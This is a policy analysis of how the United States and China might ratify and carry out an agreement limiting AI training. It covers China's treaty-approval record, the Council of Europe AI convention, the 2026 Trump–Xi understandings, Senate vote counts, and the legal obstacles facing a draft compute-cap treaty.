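Chinese AI companies lack the public lobbying routes that American companies have in Congress, and none could openly campaign to defeat an agreement that Xi supported. They can still press their case through ministries and local governments. Whether an agreement would benefit them depends on where it sets the limit. A cap that stopped the leading American companies while Chinese ones caught up would help them, but one that froze both countries at their current levels would preserve the American lead, and Chinese officials might then demand access to advanced American chips in return. China was in a similar position on nuclear testing in 1996, when it had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000.

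### What China has approved, and what it has left waiting

| Agreement | China signed | Standing Committee approved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 30 December 1996 | Almost four years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not approved | More than 30 years so far |
| Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | 27 October 1997 | 28 February 2001 | Three years and four months |
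| Covenant on civil and political rights | 5 October 1998 | Not approved | More than 28 years so far |
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 3 September 2016 | 19 weeks |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Did not sign; announced plans to join on 27 September 2019 | 20 June 2020 | 38 weeks from the announcement |
| International Organization for Mediation | 30 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | Four weeks |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 16 weeks |

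The agreements China approved most quickly were ones that required little of it or that its leaders had promoted. Two of them created organisations headquartered on Chinese territory. China was the first country to ratify the agreement on the AI organisation, and the foreign ministry presented this as proof of its commitment as founder and host (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The Paris Agreement let China choose its own emissions target. Xi had also worked with Obama on climate policy since 2014, and the Standing Committee approved the agreement on the day the two presidents handed over their documents together in Hangzhou.

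The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exporting conventional weapons, is weaker evidence that China can approve agreements quickly. China abstained when the United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013, and joined seven years later. China already had its own arms export regulations, and the treaty leaves each government to judge its own exports. Joining also let Chinese diplomats contrast China favourably with Trump, who had announced in April 2019 that the United States would not ratify the treaty.

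China's ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for an agreement with inspections. The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee approved the convention, so officials had powers over companies when it took effect. The United States, by contrast, ratified before it had such powers. China deposited its instrument of ratification on 25 April 1997, almost four months after the Standing Committee's vote. The US Senate had consented the day before, and the United States deposited its instrument on the same day as China. China may have waited to see whether the Senate would approve the convention, or it may have been working to the same deadline as the United States, since any country that missed 29 April would not have been an original member.

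### Why two treaties are still unratified

China has given a procedural explanation for not ratifying the test ban treaty. The government had sent the treaty to the NPC by 2000, and officials have since said that the legislature is considering it and that China supports the treaty's early entry into force. The NPC can approve a treaty in four weeks, so a lack of time clearly does not explain a delay of more than 25 years.

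Arms control specialists have long suspected that China is waiting for the United States to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty first. Ratifying alone would not bring the treaty into force, so China would gain little from it. Waiting also lets China keep the option to resume testing if the United States does. The military may have its own reasons to want that option, since China's nuclear arsenal is growing and its scientists have far less test data than American scientists. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive matters, because each would lead to the same delay.

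China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights. The United States ratified it in 1992, so waiting for Washington does not explain China's delay. Chinese officials say that they must first bring domestic law into line with the covenant through judicial and administrative reforms. Some laws did conflict with it. For example, the police could send people to labour camps without trial until 2013, but China did not ratify the covenant after abolishing that system. The more likely obstacle is that the covenant protects free expression, association and genuine elections, all of which could threaten the party's control.

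China found the covenant on economic and social rights easier to accept. The Standing Committee approved it in 2001 with a statement that China would apply the right to form trade unions consistently with Chinese law, which allows only one official union federation. The Standing Committee can therefore limit an agreement in the same way as the U.S. Senate, provided it wants to approve the agreement at all.

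### Does China have a ratification problem?

The approval procedure poses little difficulty in China, unlike in the United States. The party's leaders do not have to win over an opposition, and they can arrange a session, a committee report and a vote within days. They also do not risk losing a supportive majority in an election before the vote, which was a serious danger for New START in 2010.

The four-week approval in 2025 is a poor guide to how long China would take to decide on an agreement limiting AI. China's slowest approvals were for agreements that restricted its weapons, opened its industry to inspectors or affected the Communist Party's power at home. An AI limit could do the first two. It could perhaps also affect the party's power, because the party regards AI as important to economic growth and social control.

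China also has good reason to wait for the Senate. If China approved a limit first and the Senate then rejected it, Chinese leaders would have publicly accepted a restriction and received nothing in return. An agreement that binds neither country until both ratify would remove the legal risk but not the embarrassment. Two presidents can address this by joining together, as they did at the ceremony in Hangzhou. However, Obama could promise the date because he did not need a Senate vote for the Paris Agreement.

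Foreign negotiators would also find it hard to tell why China was delaying an agreement. In Washington they can count likely votes, read individual senators' objections and offer changes that might win them over. China's Council of Chairpersons can withhold an agenda item from the public, and the Standing Committee can postpone a vote when "important issues requiring further study" arise. If China delayed an AI agreement, Americans might not know whether the armed forces had objected, Xi wanted better terms or officials were waiting for a Senate vote, each of which would call for a different response.

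### What Chinese law would have to change

China has no general AI law. The 2026 legislative plan lists the "healthy development" of AI only as a subject for research and drafting and sets no date for a first reading. Existing rules focus on services. The 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore complete a very large training run without being covered by those measures.

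| Provision in an AI agreement | Likely legal basis in China |
|---|---|
| Reports on chips, data centres and training runs | State Council regulations |
| Licences for large training runs, with fines for violations | State Council regulations, or a new law |
| Prison sentences for serious violations | An amendment to the Criminal Law |
| Visits by foreign inspectors | State Council regulations, and probably exceptions in laws on secrets, data and espionage |
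| Limits on military training runs | Orders or regulations from the Central Military Commission |

The State Council could do more by itself than an American president could. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, its regulations, unlike a ministry's rules, can create a licensing requirement where no statute covers the subject. China could have a basic licensing system ready when an agreement took effect, as it did for chemicals, and write it into a statute later.

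Inspection would be harder to arrange. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An international inspectorate might not count as such a body, but companies would want to be sure before showing it their records. They would also need protection from liability under the State Secrets Law and the Counterespionage Law, the latter of which the Standing Committee widened in 2023 to cover more documents and data related to national security. Officials could approve each disclosure separately, but this would let them obstruct an inspection without openly refusing it.

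The Standing Committee can amend these laws and approve the agreement at the same session, because its rules allow it to pass an amendment in a single session. It can also amend the Criminal Law between the annual meetings of the full NPC. A new AI law would normally need at least two sessions, and several recent laws have taken three. If China insisted on a complete AI statute before ratifying, drafting it would probably take longer than the treaty vote.

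Hong Kong and Macao have their own legal systems. Under the 2023 regulations, a treaty on foreign affairs or defence applies to both territories. For other multilateral treaties, the foreign ministry generally has to ask their governments for comments. Negotiators would have to state that a limit on AI training covered both territories. Otherwise, a company might be able to move a training run from Shenzhen to a data centre in Hong Kong.

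## Agreements on AI so far: the Council of Europe convention and the US–China understandings

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it, and the convention is not yet in force. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents, and in November their presidents discussed keeping AI under human control. Neither step appears to have needed a vote in either country's legislature. A binding limit on AI training would almost certainly need one, and from January 2027 the US president's party will hold only 44 of the 100 Senate seats.

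### What the convention covers

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its convention requires governments to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must apply seven principles, including privacy, equality and accountability. They must also assess the risks of AI systems, make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, and give anyone affected by an AI-based decision a way to challenge it. Each country reports on its own progress, and the convention creates no international inspectorate.

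Very little of the convention would apply to the training of a new model. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). A company could therefore normally complete a very large training run before the convention applied to the model. The article also excludes national defence entirely and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

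Extending the convention to training would be slow, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Bringing in China would also be difficult. China took no part in the negotiations, and under Article 31, such countries can join only by invitation, after the convention has entered into force and with the unanimous consent of its parties.

### Concessions to keep the United States in the talks

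Eleven states outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and Israel. According to Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, the United States and the European Union had the most influence on the text. American negotiators and their non-European allies opposed any obligation to apply the convention's rules to private companies. The EU's AI Act covers both governments and companies, but the EU gave way because the United States might otherwise have left the talks.

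The compromise requires each country to address the risks that companies create, but lets it choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act. The United States has made no declaration and need not make one until it ratifies. The State Department called the convention "a baseline in international law for rights-respecting AI activities by governments" (quoted in Rotenberg 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). That emphasis on governments suggests that it would have chosen the second option.

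Javadi also reports that the drafting committee excluded non-governmental organisations at the request of the United States, although 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part in the wider talks as observers. His account of the American demands fits the final text. If it is right, the United States stayed in the negotiations partly because it could avoid binding rules for companies. A limit on AI training would have to include such rules.

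### One ratification of the five it needs

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. If enough countries ratified in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five needed for entry into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Albania became the 21st signatory in June, and in late October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the EU's ratification as the only one. Fifteen of the other signatories are Council of Europe members, and ratification by any three of them would meet the membership requirement.

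This requirement is much easier to meet than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention or the nuclear test ban, so it does little to explain why the convention has still not taken effect after two years. A likelier reason is that governments lose almost nothing by waiting. This convention sets no deadline and, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not restrict trade with countries that stay out.

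The other signatories may also be waiting to see what the United States does. Rotenberg, who helped draft the convention, expected the United States to influence whether other non-European countries joined, as it had with an earlier convention on cybercrime. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, after Trump had returned to office, and Uruguay signed that September. Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel have not ratified, though each may have its own reasons.

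### How the EU and the UK approve a treaty

The EU needed 20 months to approve a treaty that its own laws already largely matched.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs, subject to later approval |
| 3 June 2025 | The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes joining |
| 22 July 2025 | The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has a draft decision |
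| March 2026 | The European Parliament consents |
| 21 April 2026 | The Council adopts the decision |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies |

The European Commission issued its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) nine months after the signature, and Parliament voted nine months after that. Opposition does not seem to have caused the delay, since Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The national governments adopted Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 about six weeks later.

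None of the EU's 27 countries signed the convention separately, so their national parliaments did not have to ratify it. An agreement to limit AI training would probably also need ratification in each country if it covered military systems, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its members.

In Britain the government negotiates and ratifies treaties, and Parliament can object. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers normally present a signed treaty to Parliament and wait 21 sitting days. If neither house votes against it in that time, they may ratify. An objection from the House of Lords only obliges ministers to explain why they want to go ahead. The House of Commons can block ratification for another 21 sitting days, and can do so repeatedly. In exceptional cases ministers can skip the waiting period, unless either house has already voted against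 the treaty.

This procedure would suit an urgent agreement, because the government does not have to win a vote. But a treaty does not change British law by itself, so ministers would still need an act of Parliament to license training runs or punish violations. Britain signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature but had not ratified it two years later, and the required wait of 21 sitting days accounts for very little of that delay.

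### Could a president join without the Senate?

The R Street Institute, a Washington research organisation, wrote after the signing that the convention would have to go to the Senate and that Joe Biden's administration had given no timetable. Biden left office four months later without ratifying it, so the United States has at most the limited duties of a signatory.

The convention does not require a Senate vote. Countries can join by "acceptance", the method Obama used for the Paris Agreement. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), countries can comply through existing laws or administrative measures, and the convention is not meant to create new human rights obligations. A future president might argue that it only applies the covenant on civil and political rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, to a new technology. Opponents could answer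 that it creates new duties, such as setting up an independent oversight mechanism. The president's argument would not support a cap on training, which would need new powers over companies.

If the convention went to the Senate, senators would have little room to change it. It allows only one reservation, which lets federal countries adjust their obligations to the division of powers between national and state governments. Senators could still attach conditions that bind the president domestically, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

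### September 2026: a channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The AI incident channel resulted from the Washington summit. The two governments issued separate statements on 26 September. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries would set up a way to communicate about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. China's foreign ministry also said that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Its one-page statement gave few details.

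The channel appears to be a political commitment. Even a binding version would probably not need a vote in Congress, because it would only require officials to talk to each other. The memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963 took effect when the two governments signed it. It would be harder for officials to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report one, and a government might hesitate to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system.

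The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in China's account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, Xi still referred to artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless in a summit statement but would make a binding text ambiguous. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a limit on it could be read as covering every AI model or none that exists today.

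### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

The American account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November comes from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the next day. Lawder and Chiacu quote him describing the understanding in three ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

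The three rules differ. A warship's defences might have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, and an AI system that did so without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the other two. Bessent did not say what would make an action "major".

China's official account is broader and commits China to less. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a Xinhua report, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. According to the report, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it attributes the remarks on AI to Xi alone.

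| Step in 2026 | American account | Chinese account | Apparent legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Political commitment |
| AI dialogue (planned for November) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI | Political commitment to hold talks |
| Military crisis communications (September) | Agreed to speed up work | Agreed to sign a memorandum | Depends on the text |
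| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general | Political commitment at most |

The leaders may have agreed on the point in private, with China preferring a vaguer public version, or Bessent may have made a general exchange sound more definite than it was. The two countries' earlier understanding on nuclear weapons was clearer. In November 2024, both governments announced that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use these weapons, although this was also a political commitment.

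Trump could carry out the Shenzhen understanding without Congress, because he commands the armed forces and can order them to keep a person involved. His successor could reverse the order just as easily. Verifying compliance would be very difficult, because a weapon looks the same from the outside whether or not its software waits for a human decision. Whether officials must report the understanding to Congress as a non-binding instrument may depend on whether it is in writing.

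The understanding also does not cover AI development. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American AI companies needed to keep their lead. For now, both governments seem more willing to discuss military uses of AI than to limit its development by companies.

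The personal relationship between Trump and Xi has helped these talks, but it is a weak basis for a long commitment. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Who in Washington wants an agreement

Trump rejects global rules for AI but is willing to deal with China. Two days before his September summit with Xi, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also described AI as a race that the United States was winning "by a lot". These views leave room for a channel between two governments, but are much harder to reconcile with an international inspectorate or a shared cap on training, which would require the leading country to slow down.

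Many Democrats want more. On 23 September, before the summit, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump. A press release from the committee's Democrats, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, describes the letter as a call for a "formal agreement" with China, but the passages it quotes are more cautious. The senators supported a dialogue that would cover standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical verification of "any agreed upon terms". They did not specify whether the result should be a treaty, so the letter does not show how any of them would vote on one.

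Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, went further on 14 September when he urged Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). He compared such a treaty to the nuclear agreement Ronald Reagan reached with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s.

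Nine days later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented a bill to ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The bill would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it.

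Passing such a bill first would give American officials powers over AI companies before an agreement took effect. They lacked such powers over chemical companies in 1997. The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. That requirement would not amount to approval of an agreement, so any resulting limit would probably need another vote unless Congress clearly authorised the president to conclude the agreement.

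The order also creates a political difficulty. Casar said that some people in the AI industry objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. But China might doubt an American promise that was not backed by law. One solution is to pass the domestic limits in advance but have them take effect only when China's do.

Support for a narrower agreement goes beyond those who want a ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for one on "basic inspections and safety standards". House members would vote on a law, though not on a treaty. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but did not endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had already called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

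### What Republicans might accept

The clearest Republican positions on an agreement with China come from the administration. Bessent called the military understanding very important and said that competition over AI would not affect it. The Republican case for an agreement would probably resemble his and favor a narrow one, with no international body and no restraint on American companies. Trump argued against anything broader in his speech to the United Nations.

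Republican senators' views on domestic AI rules give some further clues. In September 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI systems, while Ted Cruz of Texas proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, so Republicans clearly do not all oppose regulating the industry. None of this shows how they would vote on an agreement with China, since a senator who wants strict rules for American companies may also distrust any promise from Beijing.

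Senators who would reject a Democrat's agreement with China as weak might accept the same text from a Republican president such as Trump. Richard Nixon, a Republican with a long record of opposing communism, negotiated the ABM Treaty with the Soviet Union, and only two senators voted against it in 1972.

### Counting votes in the Senate of 2027

Democrats won control of the Senate on 3 November 2026, as CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026) projected, and their majority will be 56 to 44. A treaty signed in Miami in December would almost certainly go to the new Senate, since the current one sits only until early January.

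If all 100 senators vote, the number of Democrats a treaty needs depends on how many Republicans support it:

| Republicans in favour (of 44) | Democrats needed for a treaty (of 56) | Democrats needed to end debate on a bill |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 23 | 16 |
| 33 | 34 | 27 |
| 22 | 45 | 38 |
| 11 | 56 | 49 |

The minimum of 11 Republicans is a quarter of the party's senators. The Chemical Weapons Convention won just over half of the Republicans who voted and New START won a third, but the test ban won only 4 of 55. If an AI treaty won the same share as New START, it would get 14 or 15 Republican votes and could pass even if three or four Democrats voted against it. The margin depends heavily on the size of the majority. In a Senate split 51 to 49, a united majority would need 16 votes from the other party, about the same share as New START won.

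Trump would start with Republican votes. If he kept every Republican and won over the 17 senators who signed Cantwell's letter, and all of them remained in the Senate, he would have 61 votes, enough to end debate on a bill but six too few to approve a treaty. He would then need Democrats who had not asked for talks, some of whom might be reluctant to give him a success. Sanders and others who want a ban might also reject a weak limit for fear that it would take the place of a stronger one.

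Either party will be able to defeat a treaty alone, but Democrats, with their majority, could also attach conditions on verification or reports to Congress without Republican votes. They will choose the majority leader and the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and so control whether a treaty reaches a vote. A president who wanted quick approval would therefore have to bring Senate Democrats into the negotiations before signing.

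## A draft limit on AI training, tested provision by provision

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. A US president could carry out only small parts of the draft alone. Most of it would need a new law, and some provisions would face constitutional objections that a Senate vote could not remove.

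The draft has no article on ratification or entry into force. Unless negotiators added one, the agreement would bind no state until every negotiating state had consented.

### What the draft would require

The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetical operations that computers perform, and sets three thresholds:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model.
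- Any run above 10²² operations needs approval. The developer must disclose all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

Some developers had already passed the top limit by 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running such models but could not train successors on that scale, unless the agreement's technical body made an exception for a use such as medicine or self-driving cars.

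Governments would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips and move it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a smaller cluster could not easily break the ban. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

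The draft also restricts research that could make these limits less effective. The restrictions cover more efficient training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, and better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited kinds of research.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. Each could veto the Council's decisions and those of the technical body. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training limits for 30 days without the Council's approval. The Council could amend the agreement without asking the other parties.

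Challenge inspections need the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections much harder to block. The draft's veto might reassure senators who dislike foreign inspectors, but it would weaken their confidence that the agreement could expose Chinese cheating.

### Three tests for each provision

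| Provision | Could the president promise it alone? | Does existing law reach companies? | New law or money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the largest training runs | Perhaps for government runs; not for companies | No | A ban or licensing law, penalties and an agency to enforce them |
| Reports and approval for smaller runs | Perhaps reports; not approval | Probably for reports only | A licensing law with protection for trade secrets |
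| Chip register and consolidation | No | Perhaps for surveys; not for orders to move chips | A law, and compensation for some owners |
| Controls on chip sales and factories | Mostly, for exports | Yes for exports; no for domestic production | A law covering domestic sales and factories |
| Research restrictions | No | Only for sharing controlled technology with foreigners | Penalties that satisfy the First Amendment |
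| Monitoring and inspections | Only at government sites | Not on the scale required | A law on access and warrants, and money for staff |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Partly | A law to override confidentiality contracts, and changes to asylum rules |
| Executive Council | Yes, to take part; no, to bind companies | No | Money for its budget, and a law on how its decisions take effect |
| Amendments | Perhaps, if the Senate had accepted the procedure | No | A new law if an amendment created new duties for companies |
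| Military action against violators | Disputed | Does not apply | Possibly authorisation from Congress |

The president can direct federal agencies and the armed forces, but needs legal authority to give orders to companies. A promise to stop a military laboratory's training run is therefore much easier to keep than a promise to stop OpenAI's.

Two provisions that have little to do with companies could be among the hardest to get through the Senate. The draft allows "Protective Actions", including military strikes as a last resort, to stop any country from developing superintelligence, whether or not it is a party to the agreement. Parties would also promise not to retaliate. Senators would ask whether the United States was promising to accept a Chinese strike on an American data centre.

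The other is withdrawal, which would require a country to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. This would discourage a sudden exit far more than the six months' notice in most arms treaties. But a future president could not leave without first giving up most of the country's AI infrastructure, and senators might refuse to consent to that.

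### Powers a president might claim

The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) explains how courts judge a president who acts alone. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran under the deal that had freed American hostages. It reasoned that Congress cannot foresee every international crisis and that its silence does not necessarily mean disapproval. Both points would help a president in an AI emergency. But the Court also relied on a long history of Congress accepting such settlements, and there is no similar history of presidents closing part of an industry. In 1952, the Court rejected President Truman's seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and that case produced Justice Jackson's test of presidential power.

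A president would do better to rely on existing statutes, though each covers only part of the draft.

**Export controls** already restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and could cover most of the draft's ban on supplying countries outside the agreement. They also apply inside the United States, where the "deemed export" rule requires a company to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign national. That could disrupt AI companies that employ many foreign researchers, but it would not stop American staff from training a model on American chips. Export controls would also hinder the draft's inspections, because showing training code to a Chinese inspector could require a licence.

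The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president subsidise the production of critical goods and require companies to prioritise government contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Presidents have mainly used these powers to increase supply. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports one such use in October. The act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

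A president could try using the act's power to allocate scarce materials, arguing that defence work needed the chips more than large training runs did. Using a power to allocate chips to ban one use of them would be a stretch. Congress may also narrow the power. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit control over the general civilian distribution of a material to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

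The act is a firmer basis for reporting requirements, which Joe Biden used it to impose in 2023. But its main powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in late 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its text of a stopgap spending law. The law's funding runs only to 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An AI limit that relied on the act could lapse because of a budget dispute unrelated to AI.

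**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president restrict certain foreign-related transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026). Donald Trump used the act to impose tariffs in 2025, but the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 20 February 2026 that it does not authorize them (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026).

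*Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress. A ban on training is not a tax, so the decision does not rule one out. The bigger obstacle is that IEEPA covers only foreign-related transactions. A president could probably use it to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips, but an American company training its own model at home may involve no foreign transaction. IEEPA also protects the exchange of "informational materials" with other countries, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

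The Court has also become wary of finding sweeping powers in old statutes. In 2022 it limited the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over power plants because Congress had not clearly granted the power the agency claimed. A cap that stopped the country's most valuable companies from developing their main product would invite the same objection.

Even if its legal basis is weak, the cap might still stay in effect while courts hear the case. Trump's tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled because lower courts had paused their own decisions against him, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But judges might instead suspend the AI cap at once, and China would have little reason to rely on it.

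### Property, inspections and trade secrets

Congress could supply most of the missing powers, but neither a statute nor a treaty can override the Constitution. The Supreme Court confirmed this for international agreements in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about military trials of American civilians overseas.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate chips by taking them under this provision. The amendment does not authorise officials to take anything, however, so Congress would first have to pass a law. At the draft's 2025 price, the chips in a single data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost the government about $3 billion.

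The draft reduces this cost by letting owners keep their chips and leaving large data centres where they are. Companies could still claim that a ban on training had destroyed much of their investment's value. The government would have a good answer in a 1958 Supreme Court case about gold mines, which officials had ordered to close during the Second World War so that miners would move to more urgent work. The Court held that the owners were not owed compensation, partly because the government had not taken possession of the mines. AI companies would lose less than the mine owners did, since they could keep selling access to existing models. But the draft could stop large training runs for decades, while the mines were closed only temporarily.

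Inspections could create stronger claims that the government has taken private property. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it, but said ordinary health and safety inspections were different. The draft's commentary compares its monitoring to that of nuclear power plants, where the government stations two resident inspectors, and slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without inspectors present. Congress could make inspection a condition of a licence to run a large data centre. Admitting officials from a rival government would still be harder to justify than admitting American safety inspectors.

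The draft's inspections raise the same Fourth Amendment warrant problem as inspections of chemical plants. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four, including mining and firearms sales. A licensing law might eventually add large AI data centres to that list. Until then, inspectors would often need the owner's consent or a quickly issued warrant to get access within the 24 hours the draft requires. The draft also proposes that American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, who could refuse to give answers that might incriminate them.

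Better technology could make the agreement easier to reconcile with these rights. If chips reported their own location and use, inspectors would need to make fewer visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that physical inspections could begin immediately but that most technical methods needed years of development. An agreement that had to start soon would therefore rely on the most intrusive methods.

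Trade secrets may support the strongest property claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects them as property and that the government can owe compensation for disclosing them. Under the draft, the technical body must pass all the information it receives to both the United States and China. An AI company could argue that Congress was forcing it to hand its most valuable methods to its main foreign competitors. Drafters could reduce the problem by letting inspectors examine code at the company's site but barring them from sharing it with their governments.

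### Research and free speech

The draft's research restrictions are the provisions most likely to fail in court, because publishing a paper or teaching a class is speech protected by the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to bans imposed before publication. Running a program on thousands of chips, by contrast, is largely conduct, which the government can regulate.

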